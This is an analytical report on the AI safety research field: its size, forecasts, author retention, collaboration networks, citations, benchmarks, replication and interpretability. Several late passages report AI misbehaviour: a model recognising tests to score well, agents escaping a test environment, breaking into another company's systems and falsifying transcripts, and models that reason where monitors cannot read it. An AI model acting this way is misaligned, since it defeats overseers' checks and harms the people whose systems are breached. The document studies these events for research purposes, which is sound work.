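The forecast of 1,000 researchers is likely to come true on time, at least on McAleese's list. From 604 in September 2025, the field needs to grow about 18% a year to reach 1,000 by September 2028, or 11% a year to reach it by September 2030. If it keeps growing at 21% to 45% a year, it will reach 1,000 between early 2027 and spring 2028.

### Did output rise in step with researchers?

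McAleese also expected the number of posts and papers to grow at the same rate as the number of researchers. If there were five times as many researchers by the end of the decade, there should be five times as many papers a year.

At first sight, this forecast was badly wrong. From 2022 to 2025, McAleese's count of technical researchers grew by a factor of 2.2, while safety papers in the conference tracker grew by a factor of 15.5, from 48 to 744. Conference papers per listed researcher rose from 0.17 to 1.2. The error is +1.96, the largest in this section.

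But McAleese forecast the output of a particular community, while the tracker counts conference papers by anyone and leaves out posts and reports. A fair test would follow the same people's posts, preprints and papers over several years.

A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a finding that Alignment Forum posts and arXiv preprints on alignment rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. That is at least a twentyfold rise, while the number of researchers rose about ninefold, from 30 to 277. But posts grew much faster than preprints, and the Alignment Forum only started in 2018, according to McAleese's data. A new website for short pieces will raise the number of posts per researcher even if nobody does more research.

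Output has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, though by much less than the conference figures suggest. McAleese didn't account for new outlets, people joining from other fields or help from AI, all of which tend to make output grow faster than the number of researchers.

### Forecasts of AI governance

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of the number of AI governance researchers, their papers or their funding. McAleese's 2022 curves covered only technical work. The closest is McAleese's 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, which used the same 28% growth rate for the whole field, including governance. At that rate, the 86 non-technical staff of 2022 would have grown to 180 by 2025. McAleese counted 489, an error of +1.00. Leaving out the government offices, campaigners and watchdogs reduces the count to 319 and the error to +0.57. As with the technical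 staff, some of the remaining error comes from a longer list.

Forecasters have paid more attention to policy itself. Metaculus shows a 33% chance that the US government will maintain a list of AI safety incidents by 2030, and an 11% chance that AI labs will collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030. The outcomes will be weak evidence of how many people study governance or how well they do it.

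Yes-or-no questions about the technical field can be hard to resolve. On the same list, 24 forecasters gave a 21% chance that Fields medallists, winners of the best-known prize in mathematics, would try AI safety by 2030. One medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, is establishing the mathematicians' institute that Coefficient Giving agreed to fund in 2026. The question's wording determines whether founding such an institute counts as trying AI safety and how many medallists are needed.

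### Who made the forecasts, and which way they erred

Most of these forecasts come from Metaculus users, and probably few of them had inside knowledge of the field. Between 23 and 84 people answered each of the main questions, and in 2021 only six to ten had answered each of Dillon's questions about particular causes. The small numbers may not have reduced accuracy much, since Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters among questions with 25 to 100 forecasters each.

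Expertise may have mattered more. Prieto scored forecasts by how much probability they gave to the actual outcome, and a forecast that treated every allowed value as equally likely scored zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. An earlier set of AI questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 and showed no bias. But only 11 of those questions were numerical and had answers, and they may have been easier.

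The paper forecasts were slightly too high, while the forecasts of Open Philanthropy's grants and McAleese's forecasts on the raw 2025 list were too low.

Forecasters may tend to overestimate papers and underestimate money, or their errors may depend more on the period being forecast than on what is being measured. All the paper results so far cover periods that ended by February 2023, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on published research, and the largest underestimates are for 2025. Only the 2021 grants, which were moderately above the forecast, do not fit this pattern.

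The date probably matters, because forecasters at the time also underestimated progress in AI. In a large 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) gave probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Experts did better, with 21% to 44%. Coefficient Giving cites rapid AI progress as a main reason for spending more on safety, so anyone who underestimated the progress would probably have underestimated the spending too.

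The question on the number of papers, due to resolve on 31 December, will help separate the two explanations. Forecasters have so far overestimated paper counts, but this question covers the years in which they underestimated almost everything else. A total well above 7,121 would suggest that they failed to foresee the boom after ChatGPT in papers as well as in money.

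## Who does the research: retention, collaboration and outsiders

Two fields of the same size can be very different communities. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 authors in one field this year have published on the subject before, so many people know what others have already tried, while in another field of 1,000 only 100 have, and most of each year's authors never return. Three indicators help distinguish such fields: how many authors return, how widely joint work connects them, and how many researchers outside the dedicated organisations take up the subject.

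### How many authors come back

Author retention is the share of one year's authors who publish in the field again within a set period:

three-year retention = authors of a given year who publish in the field again within three years / all authors of that year

No published study seems to measure retention in AI safety or AI governance. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 155,620 people who posted a computer science preprint on arXiv in 2021, 44% also posted one in 2025. Among people publishing in computer science for the first time, those with an experienced co-author were 1.37 times as likely to publish again within three years as those who started in a team of newcomers. The gap was 19.2 percentage points, which implies rates of about 71% and 52%. Experienced researchers may choose more promising newcomers to work with. But if working with them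 helps keep people in research, the shortage of supervisors in AI safety will reduce retention as well as hiring.

Rates for a single small field should be lower, because someone who changes topic leaves the field but not computer science. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (Švábenský, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) covers the main conference in learning analytics, a young field that uses data about students to improve teaching. Between 15% and 30% of new authors published there again within three years, with no upward trend as the field aged. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports similar results for a Brazilian AI conference, where year-to-year retention was 16%.

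For AI safety, the nearest substitute is Roytburg and Miller's count of papers per author in their collection of safety and ethics research.

| Community | Period | Authors who appear only once |
|---|---|---|
| Learning analytics conference | 15 years | 71% |
| Brazilian AI conference | 11 years | 80.5% |
| AI safety and ethics, twelve conferences | 6 years | 78% |

By this measure, retention in AI safety and ethics research looks ordinary. The AI authors had less time to return, but they could publish at twelve conferences instead of one.

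The share of one-time authors is a poor guide to retention in a fast-growing field. Suppose 100 people publish in a field's first year, the number of newcomers doubles every year, and 40% of newcomers publish again the next year. After six years, 5,060 of the field's 6,300 authors (about 80%) have only one paper, mostly because the 3,200 newest authors have not had time to write another.

It is also too early to measure three-year retention for most safety researchers. In the conference tracker, 91% of safety papers date from 2024 or later, and people who joined in 2024 will not have had three full years to return until the end of 2027. The latest group with a complete record is from 2022, when there were only 48 papers.

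Retention rates based on published papers also miss some people who stay in the field. OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, according to Transformer, so a researcher who moved to one of them might seem to have left. A governance researcher who takes a government job may stop publishing and have more influence than before. Measuring the retention of institutions as well is useful. At the Brazilian conference, institutional retention averaged 46.5%, nearly three times the rate for authors, as we would expect if university groups continue while their students come and go.

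### How a field becomes connected

In a collaboration network, each point is an author, and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. A connected group is a set of authors who are all linked to one another, directly or through other authors.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, traced these networks in eight fields, including string theory, quantum computing and carbon nanotubes. The successful fields began as many small, separate groups. One group then began to absorb the others, growing from a small fraction of the authors to a majority. Cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, never went through this change, despite hundreds of papers by many authors.

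A toy network shows how quickly the change can happen. Twelve people write four papers in separate groups of three. Three more papers then link the groups in a chain, each written by one person from a group and one from the next. Finally, two people at opposite ends of the chain write a paper together.

| Stage | Links | Largest connected group | Longest route between two members |
|---|---|---|---|
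| Four separate papers | 12 | 3 of 12 authors | 1 link |
| Three papers join the groups in a chain | 15 | 12 of 12 | 7 links |
| One paper joins the two ends | 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 links |

Suppose a field has 12 authors in four separate groups of three, and each author has written with the other two in their group. Three papers, each by two authors from different groups, could connect all four groups. The number of co-author links would rise by only a quarter, from 12 to 15, but the largest connected group would grow from 25% of the authors to all of them. If four new groups of three had arrived instead, the number of authors would have doubled and the largest group's share would have fallen to 12.5%. The number of authors grows only in the second case, where there are no new collaborations across groups.

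The other measure is an exponent that shows whether collaboration becomes denser as a field grows:

links = constant × authors^exponent

If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the links, and the average number of collaborators per person stays the same. An exponent of 1.36 means that the links grow 2.57 times when the number of authors doubles, so the average person has 28% more collaborators. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) reports exponents from 1.05 for research on H5N1 influenza to 1.38 for cosmological inflation. Cold fusion was the only field with an exponent consistent with 1.

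They interpret the change as the point when researchers share enough questions, concepts and methods to work together widely. It happened when H5N1 influenza research had 18 authors, quantum computing had 171 and sustainability science had 6,285, so a field's headcount is a poor guide to whether it has become connected.

Some respectable subjects don't follow the pattern either. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a program to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by their wording. The pattern generally held, but the network for research on how materials conduct stayed a loose chain of groups, and the one for research on the mechanical properties of materials never formed a large group. A scattered network is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a field. The program may also have grouped people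 who used similar words but did not see themselves as colleagues.

Larger teams can also raise the exponent even if contact between groups doesn't increase. A paper with three authors creates up to 3 links, and one with five creates up to 10. Li and colleagues found that the average computer science preprint had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. Anyone who calculates an exponent for AI safety should compare it with the exponent for other machine-learning papers with teams of the same size.

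### The network of AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller built the main collaboration network so far, from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They used it to check whether safety and ethics researchers work together, and found that 83.1% of links joined people in the same field. If field had made no difference, the figure would have been about 51%, given the number of authors who wrote only about safety or only about ethics.

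This result may exaggerate the split, because 51% of the authors in the network had written about both subjects. The figures for links within safety (73.5%) and within ethics (68.2%) are consistent with the overall figure of 83.1% only if the calculation used two categories, so it must have left out the authors who wrote about both or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, it doesn't show how much people who work on both subjects connect the two communities.

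Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence therefore comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, and would appear between almost any two halves of it.

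They have better evidence that the two sides are far apart. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

The shuffled figure also gives a rough estimate of the size of the largest connected group, which Bettencourt and colleagues would want to know. If labels are random, a safety–ethics pair is a random pair, so about 21.5% of all pairs must be within five links. If nearly all these pairs belong to one group containing a fraction f of the authors, then f² is at least 0.215 and f is at least 46%. The network has therefore probably formed one large group, but this result is for a Broad count that combines safety with ethics and includes only people with two or more papers. The core of AI safety on a Narrow count could be more tightly connected, or it could consist of several groups that rarely work together.

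Citations can also show how research is connected. CSET grouped papers that cite one another and looked separately for clusters on robustness, interpretability and teaching systems what people want. It left open whether AI safety was one research field or several. People who never write together may still read and cite each other's work, so citations can connect a field before co-authorship does.

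### Papers from outside the dedicated organisations

An organisation-backed paper has a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder. The conference tracker's makers looked for such links in authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. They found them in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. Organisation-backed papers grew thirtyfold, while other safety papers grew about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804.

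Those growth factors depend on very few early papers. If one more paper from 2019 had had a backer, they would have been 25 and 268. The decline in the organisations' share is much more certain. Of the about 600 papers they backed over the whole period, about 450 were published before 2026. That was 34% of the 1,329 papers published before 2026, compared with 16% in 2026.

This helps explain why conference safety papers increased 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff roughly doubled. If the organisations backed 56% of safety papers in 2022, the same share as in 2019, and 16% in 2025, the same share as in 2026, then papers without their backing would have risen from 21 to 627, accounting for 87% of the total increase. If the organisations still backed a third of the papers in 2025, outsiders would account for 68% of the increase.

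Even the organisation-backed papers grew faster than staff numbers, from 27 to 117 on the first of these assumptions. One reason may be that many of these papers come from fellows or university researchers with a grant, few of whom are on McAleese's staff list. New outlets and help from AI may also have contributed.

Higher output per person is unlikely to explain most of the increase in outside papers. Li and colleagues divided each computer science preprint equally among its authors, so that:

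papers = number of authors × average papers per author

They found that the increase in authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in preprints from 2022 to 2025. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41% on average, but many less productive newcomers cancelled this out. If conference safety papers followed the same pattern, the number of people writing them also rose about fifteenfold.

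Roytburg and Miller's collection has 3.2 different authors per paper. At that ratio, the 804 outside papers of 2026 had around 2,600 authors, more than four times the technical staff on McAleese's list. Many of them probably spend only part of their time on safety. If they spend a quarter of their time on it on average, they add about 650 full-time equivalents, enough to double the field. The field's size depends heavily on this fraction, which nobody has measured.

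### Where the outside papers come from

The rise in outside papers could mean that AI safety has become a normal subject of machine-learning research, that people have attached its name to work they were already doing, or that the tracker's list of organisations is too short.

Some papers probably count as outside work only because the tracker's list of organisations and funders is short. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports a record number of new organisations in 2024 and government funding that overtook philanthropy around 2023. If the list lacks some of these new organisations and public funders, the tracker will count their papers as outside work. The tracker's makers also searched only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and they call their figures a lower bound.

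But the list would have to be very incomplete to explain the whole change. If the organisations' share had stayed at 34%, they would have backed 323 of the 954 papers in 2026, and the search would have missed more than half of those. The search would also have to have become much worse recently, since a constant error rate would have lowered the earlier share too. If the tracker's list were as incomplete as McAleese's first survey, and so included only 61% of organisation-backed papers in 2026, the true number would be about 246, or 26% of the total.

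The tracker can also overcount. Its rules credited some papers to Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, because a member of the institute was a co-author or mentor. A paper by a DeepMind researcher who normally works on something else would also count.

Relabelling is harder to rule out because many people were already working on nearby subjects. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates up to November 2023 and kept 383 whose authors gave the need for safe AI as a motive. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring. Much of this work continues older research in control theory, reliability engineering and computer security, and researchers could do it without being interested in existential risk.

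The tracker puts most research of that kind in a separate class, and in Silva and Oduro's data, the number of safety papers grew fast even when the topics most open to reclassification are excluded. A robustness researcher who now attacks chatbots has made a meaningful change of subject, even if the methods are familiar. This also counts as uptake, though the researcher need not have changed their view of the risks.

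The growth therefore seems to come mostly from mainstream researchers who have really taken up the subject, some of whom work directly with the companies. DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the tracker's safety papers and led 42 of them, so researchers elsewhere led the other 65.

Uptake has been very uneven, however. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. These subjects suit ordinary machine-learning researchers, who can study them with public models and standard tests. Outsiders have taken up much less of the work on scheming or on controlling a model that resists its users. Silva and Oduro also report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences, but so did 97.5% of all the papers they searched, so the 97.1% figure is not evidence that safety researchers favour those conferences.

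The tracker has too few AI governance papers for the same comparison, and nobody has sorted the much larger legal and political literature by who employed or funded its authors.

### Closed forums and standards of evidence

Sociologists have criticised the core community for setting its own standards. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another, with the same institutions recruiting people, teaching them what to worry about and judging their work. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where their claims gain influence.

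If Ahmed and colleagues are right, high retention and a dense collaboration network are not necessarily good signs. Researchers may stay because they share a conviction, and work together because they already agree. Neither measure shows whether they check each other's results or only confirm each other's assumptions.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. It also reports complaints from researchers in language processing that newcomers to interpretability ignore established conferences and rediscover existing methods. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI systems with studies from fifty years ago that claimed to have taught apes language. Its authors warn that a small, overlapping group writes most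 papers on scheming, and that people who already fear such behaviour may read too much into a model's actions.

Defenders of the forums reply that conventional review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI research. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have a chatbot write their reviews. Machine-learning researchers outside safety also read preprints long before a conference accepts them, so the safety community is less unusual than it may seem. Forum discussions can be quick and detailed, and anyone can read the criticism.

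Speed is a good reason to publish on a forum first, but not to skip conferences, because writing for strangers forces authors to explain assumptions that their colleagues never question. In 2023 the professor David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given for avoiding conferences. Some said they did not know how to write conference papers. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is close to what the critics allege.

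The growth in outside papers weakens the criticism for the conference literature, where people with no known tie to the dedicated organisations now write most of the safety papers. The criticism remains much stronger for research on scheming, control and other catastrophic-risk topics that outsiders have hardly taken up.

Peer review has not made the evidence much more varied, either. Silva and Oduro recorded what kinds of evidence each paper used.

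| Kind of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, and that share hardly changed as the field grew. Silva and Oduro attribute this to a narrow idea of safety. But nearly all these papers passed review at mainstream conferences, so machine-learning researchers' habits may explain the low share as much as those of people on the forums. Comparing the safety papers with ordinary machine-learning papers from the same conferences would help to settle this.

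Some critics would not be satisfied even if the whole field moved into the mainstream. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in computer science publications. On this view, the field also needs scrutiny from people outside computer science.

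### Measurements that nobody has published

Most of the missing indicators would be easy to calculate. The tracker's data and code are public, and each safety paper links to a page that names its authors. Švábenský and colleagues have also published the code they used for learning analytics.

| Missing indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Retention in AI safety | List the authors of each year's safety papers and look for their names on later ones. Use one-year retention until three years have passed. |
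| Largest connected group and exponent | Build the network year by year, then do the same for random sets of other papers with equally large teams. |
| Earlier work of outside authors | Collect each author's papers from the previous five years and classify them by the tracker's rules. |
| Time that outsiders spend on safety | Divide each author's safety papers by all of that author's papers from the same year. |
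| Retention in AI governance | List the authors of reports by governance organisations and check their jobs three years later. |

Studying authors' earlier work would be the best way to separate relabelling from new interest. An author who moved from image compression to alignment has clearly changed subject. One who published on adversarial examples every year from 2019 and now publishes on jailbreaks is harder to classify, and someone would have to read the papers. Li and colleagues found that about three quarters of people who post their first computer science preprint on arXiv have already published elsewhere, so we should expect few outside authors to be new to research.

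Matching names to people is the main technical difficulty. A program that treats two people with the same name as one will record a return that never happened and may join two groups that have no contact. If one person publishes under two versions of a name, the program will record a false departure and miss a collaboration link. These errors matter most in the small early cohorts. With about 150 authors in 2022, ten false matches would raise measured retention by nearly seven percentage points.

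## Whether results accumulate

Researchers can stay in a field and be well connected to each other without learning much. Results accumulate when later work relies on earlier findings and researchers drop findings that turn out to be wrong, but a count of papers doesn't measure either of these.

Results can also lose their value, especially in a field whose subject keeps changing:

useful results next year = useful results this year × (1 − share that becomes obsolete) + new useful results

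Suppose a field adds 100 useful results a year, and 20% of its stock of useful results becomes obsolete every year. The stock levels off at 500, where losses equal gains. If the field doubles its output to 200 a year, but faster change in AI raises the obsolete share to 40%, the stock stays at 500.

AI safety researchers already face this problem. A common way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working on a task. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, research on reading chains of thought will become less useful even if it was all correct. Nobody seems to have measured how fast safety results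 in general become obsolete.

### Do large fields progress more slowly?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected a flood of papers to slow a field in two ways. First, overloaded readers and reviewers would judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, so authors would stay close to them. Second, many new ideas arriving at once would divide readers' attention, leaving too little for any one idea to spread gradually through the field.

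The citation records fit both expectations. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

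Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The last column of the table shows their percentages multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year | Papers that disrupt more than they develop | Papers in the most disruptive 5% | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|---|
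| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers as another therefore has only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

Field size may not be the cause, since fields usually get older as they grow. When Chu and Evans control for time and for lasting differences between subjects in their *Supplementary Information*, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would add 0.18, whereas the simple comparison showed a difference of 0.49. Size still seems to matter, but much less than that comparison suggests.

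It is also unclear how large a field AI safety should count as. Silva and Oduro's count of 1,282 papers in 2025 would put it among the small fields, and ETO's broad count would put it in the middle row of the table. But people who study language model safety also have to follow machine learning in general, which is enormous, so they may be as overloaded as anyone in a large field. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers in a small new field may explore many directions until they settle on a fruitful set of central works. In such a field, a more stable list of most-cited papers could be a sign of progress.

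Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied research effort instead of papers. In many economic models, long-run growth is the product of two terms:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort was rising substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. For example, the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving, but steady percentage growth needed ever more people.

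The estimated number of technical safety researchers grew by a similar factor, from about 30 to about 600, in eight years. Nobody can tell whether their productivity fell, because AI safety has no measure of output like chip density. Productivity may have risen at first, because a new field still has easy problems and may need a minimum number of people before anyone can specialise or build shared tools. Safety researchers lack the single, well-defined target that the chip industry had, and they have to keep up with models that other people are changing.

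### Citations

AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, according to ETO. This is some evidence that other researchers notice the work, but the comparison has several biases.

Citation habits vary by subject. If a smaller share of safety articles than of other articles come from applied fields where papers attract few citations, safety articles will have a higher average even if each gets only as many citations as similar papers. A popular topic such as large language models can also raise the average, because papers about it have more potential readers.

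The effect of age is harder to predict. Safety research, as ETO defines it, has grown faster than AI research as a whole, so its articles are younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. But a fast-growing field also produces many new papers that cite earlier work. ETO's earlier figures for 2017 to 2022 were 33 citations for safety and 16 for AI in general. The fall from 33 to 28 for safety could mean that newcomers' papers are less useful, or only that the newer set has a larger share of recent papers.

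A few famous papers can also dominate an average. If 99 papers have 10 citations each and one has 1,800, the average is 28. A median would show what happens to a typical paper. To remove most of the other biases, researchers can compare each paper with its neighbours:

relative citations = a paper's citations / average citations of papers from the same year, topic and type of venue

Nobody seems to have published relative citations for a narrow definition of AI safety. Even these don't distinguish approval from criticism, and members of a small community can raise one another's scores. The conference tracker's makers suggest checking next whether papers from safety organisations cite work by people outside those organisations.

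### Benchmarks as evidence of progress

Models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) may rise year after year simply because the models are more capable, so rising scores don't necessarily show that safety research is accumulating.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. As each model's capabilities score, they used the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capabilities also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

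| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as approving loans | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

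The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the top three benchmarks in the table behave much like additional tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. The correlation can also depend on the scoring rule. Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy itself.

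A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may be safer for the people who rely on it, but its score would probably have risen without any safety research, so the rise is poor evidence that the field has achieved something. A low correlation is not enough either, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one. These correlations describe models that are now old and would need to be recalculated for current systems.

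Researchers have since examined more directly whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and the designers gave a principled reason for the distinction in only 14 of those.

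Yu and colleagues also propose weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an early model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. With Yu and colleagues' figures for real use, their formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 requests of all kinds, and one unrefused sexual request in every 110. These frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the failure rates differ by a factor of only seven. The value that Yu and colleagues print for sexual content does not match their formula. The method assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the benchmark, and it does not account for how much harm each failure does.

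A single score also assumes that there is a single thing to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) makes this point about HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. HarmBench scores can measure a general tendency to refuse such requests only if models have one. If a model's willingness to write malware were unrelated to its willingness to write threats, the average would describe neither. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that safety benchmarks disagree substantially with one another.

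Measuring progress over several years is even harder. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, reports that the tests quickly go out of date and that many public ones lose their validity as questions leak into training data or models reach the top score. If researchers replace an outdated test, they can't compare new scores directly with old ones, but if they keep it, the scores no longer measure progress. They could link the old and new tests by running both on the same models for a while.

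Models can also recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's alignment tests, a sudden improvement. The model had become better at noticing that it was being tested and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original score alone would therefore have overstated progress.

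### Replication

Repeating studies can remove most wrong findings. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their studies confirm 80% of the true ideas and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. They will publish 80 correct findings and 45 wrong ones, so 36% will be wrong. Ten times as many papers of the same kind would produce ten times as many errors. But if other researchers repeat all 125 studies once, about 64 correct findings and two wrong ones will survive, so only about 3% will be wrong.

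Nobody seems to have counted replication attempts in AI safety, so replication rates are unknown. Some results may be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks in general, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't easily tell whether one model really did better than another.

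Limited access to models also makes results hard to reproduce. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated on site for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Other people can reread the transcripts, but they can't repeat the behaviour to see what caused it.

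A useful study would take a random sample of influential safety papers and repeat each experiment on both the original model and a current one. This would distinguish two kinds of failure that a single replication rate would mix. A finding that fails on the original model was probably wrong, while one that holds there but fails on the current model was correct but has become obsolete.

### Methods that companies and governments use

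A company that pays to run a safety method has some reason to find out whether it works, so adoption is better evidence that a method works than publication is, but only if the company uses the method where it matters. OpenAI was not running its current system for monitoring chains of thought at the time of the July breach, and says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand.

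Henry also searched the reports on the incident for signs of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". By contrast, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into investigating the company's own incidents. Anthropic is also starting to base production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

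Methods can be adopted before there is good evidence that they work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A company's interest in a method is even weaker evidence than adoption. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has talked with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. Such talks suggest that Goodfire's people or tools are valuable, but perhaps for reasons other than safety.

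The most useful figures would come from planting known misbehaviour and publishing the percentage each monitor catches and its false alarm rate. Repeating the test with each new model would also show how quickly a method becomes less effective.

### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference tracker, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers (28%). In its best-known programme, mechanistic interpretability, researchers tried to break a network into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce its behaviour. A complete explanation might let people check a model's aims directly instead of inferring them from what it does.

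Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped each item would correspond to a recognisable concept. They judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the original activity and how few items it needed.

The team improved these scores but later decided the scores had been a poor guide, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. It learned more from predictions that could fail. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoder's items to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Using autoencoders to make models forget information also gave poor results. The autoencoders were still useful for exploration.

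In December 2025 the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be convincing evidence of progress towards the real aim. Its main example is the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which researchers found that the test had stopped working without needing to explain the whole model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* treats this "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda.

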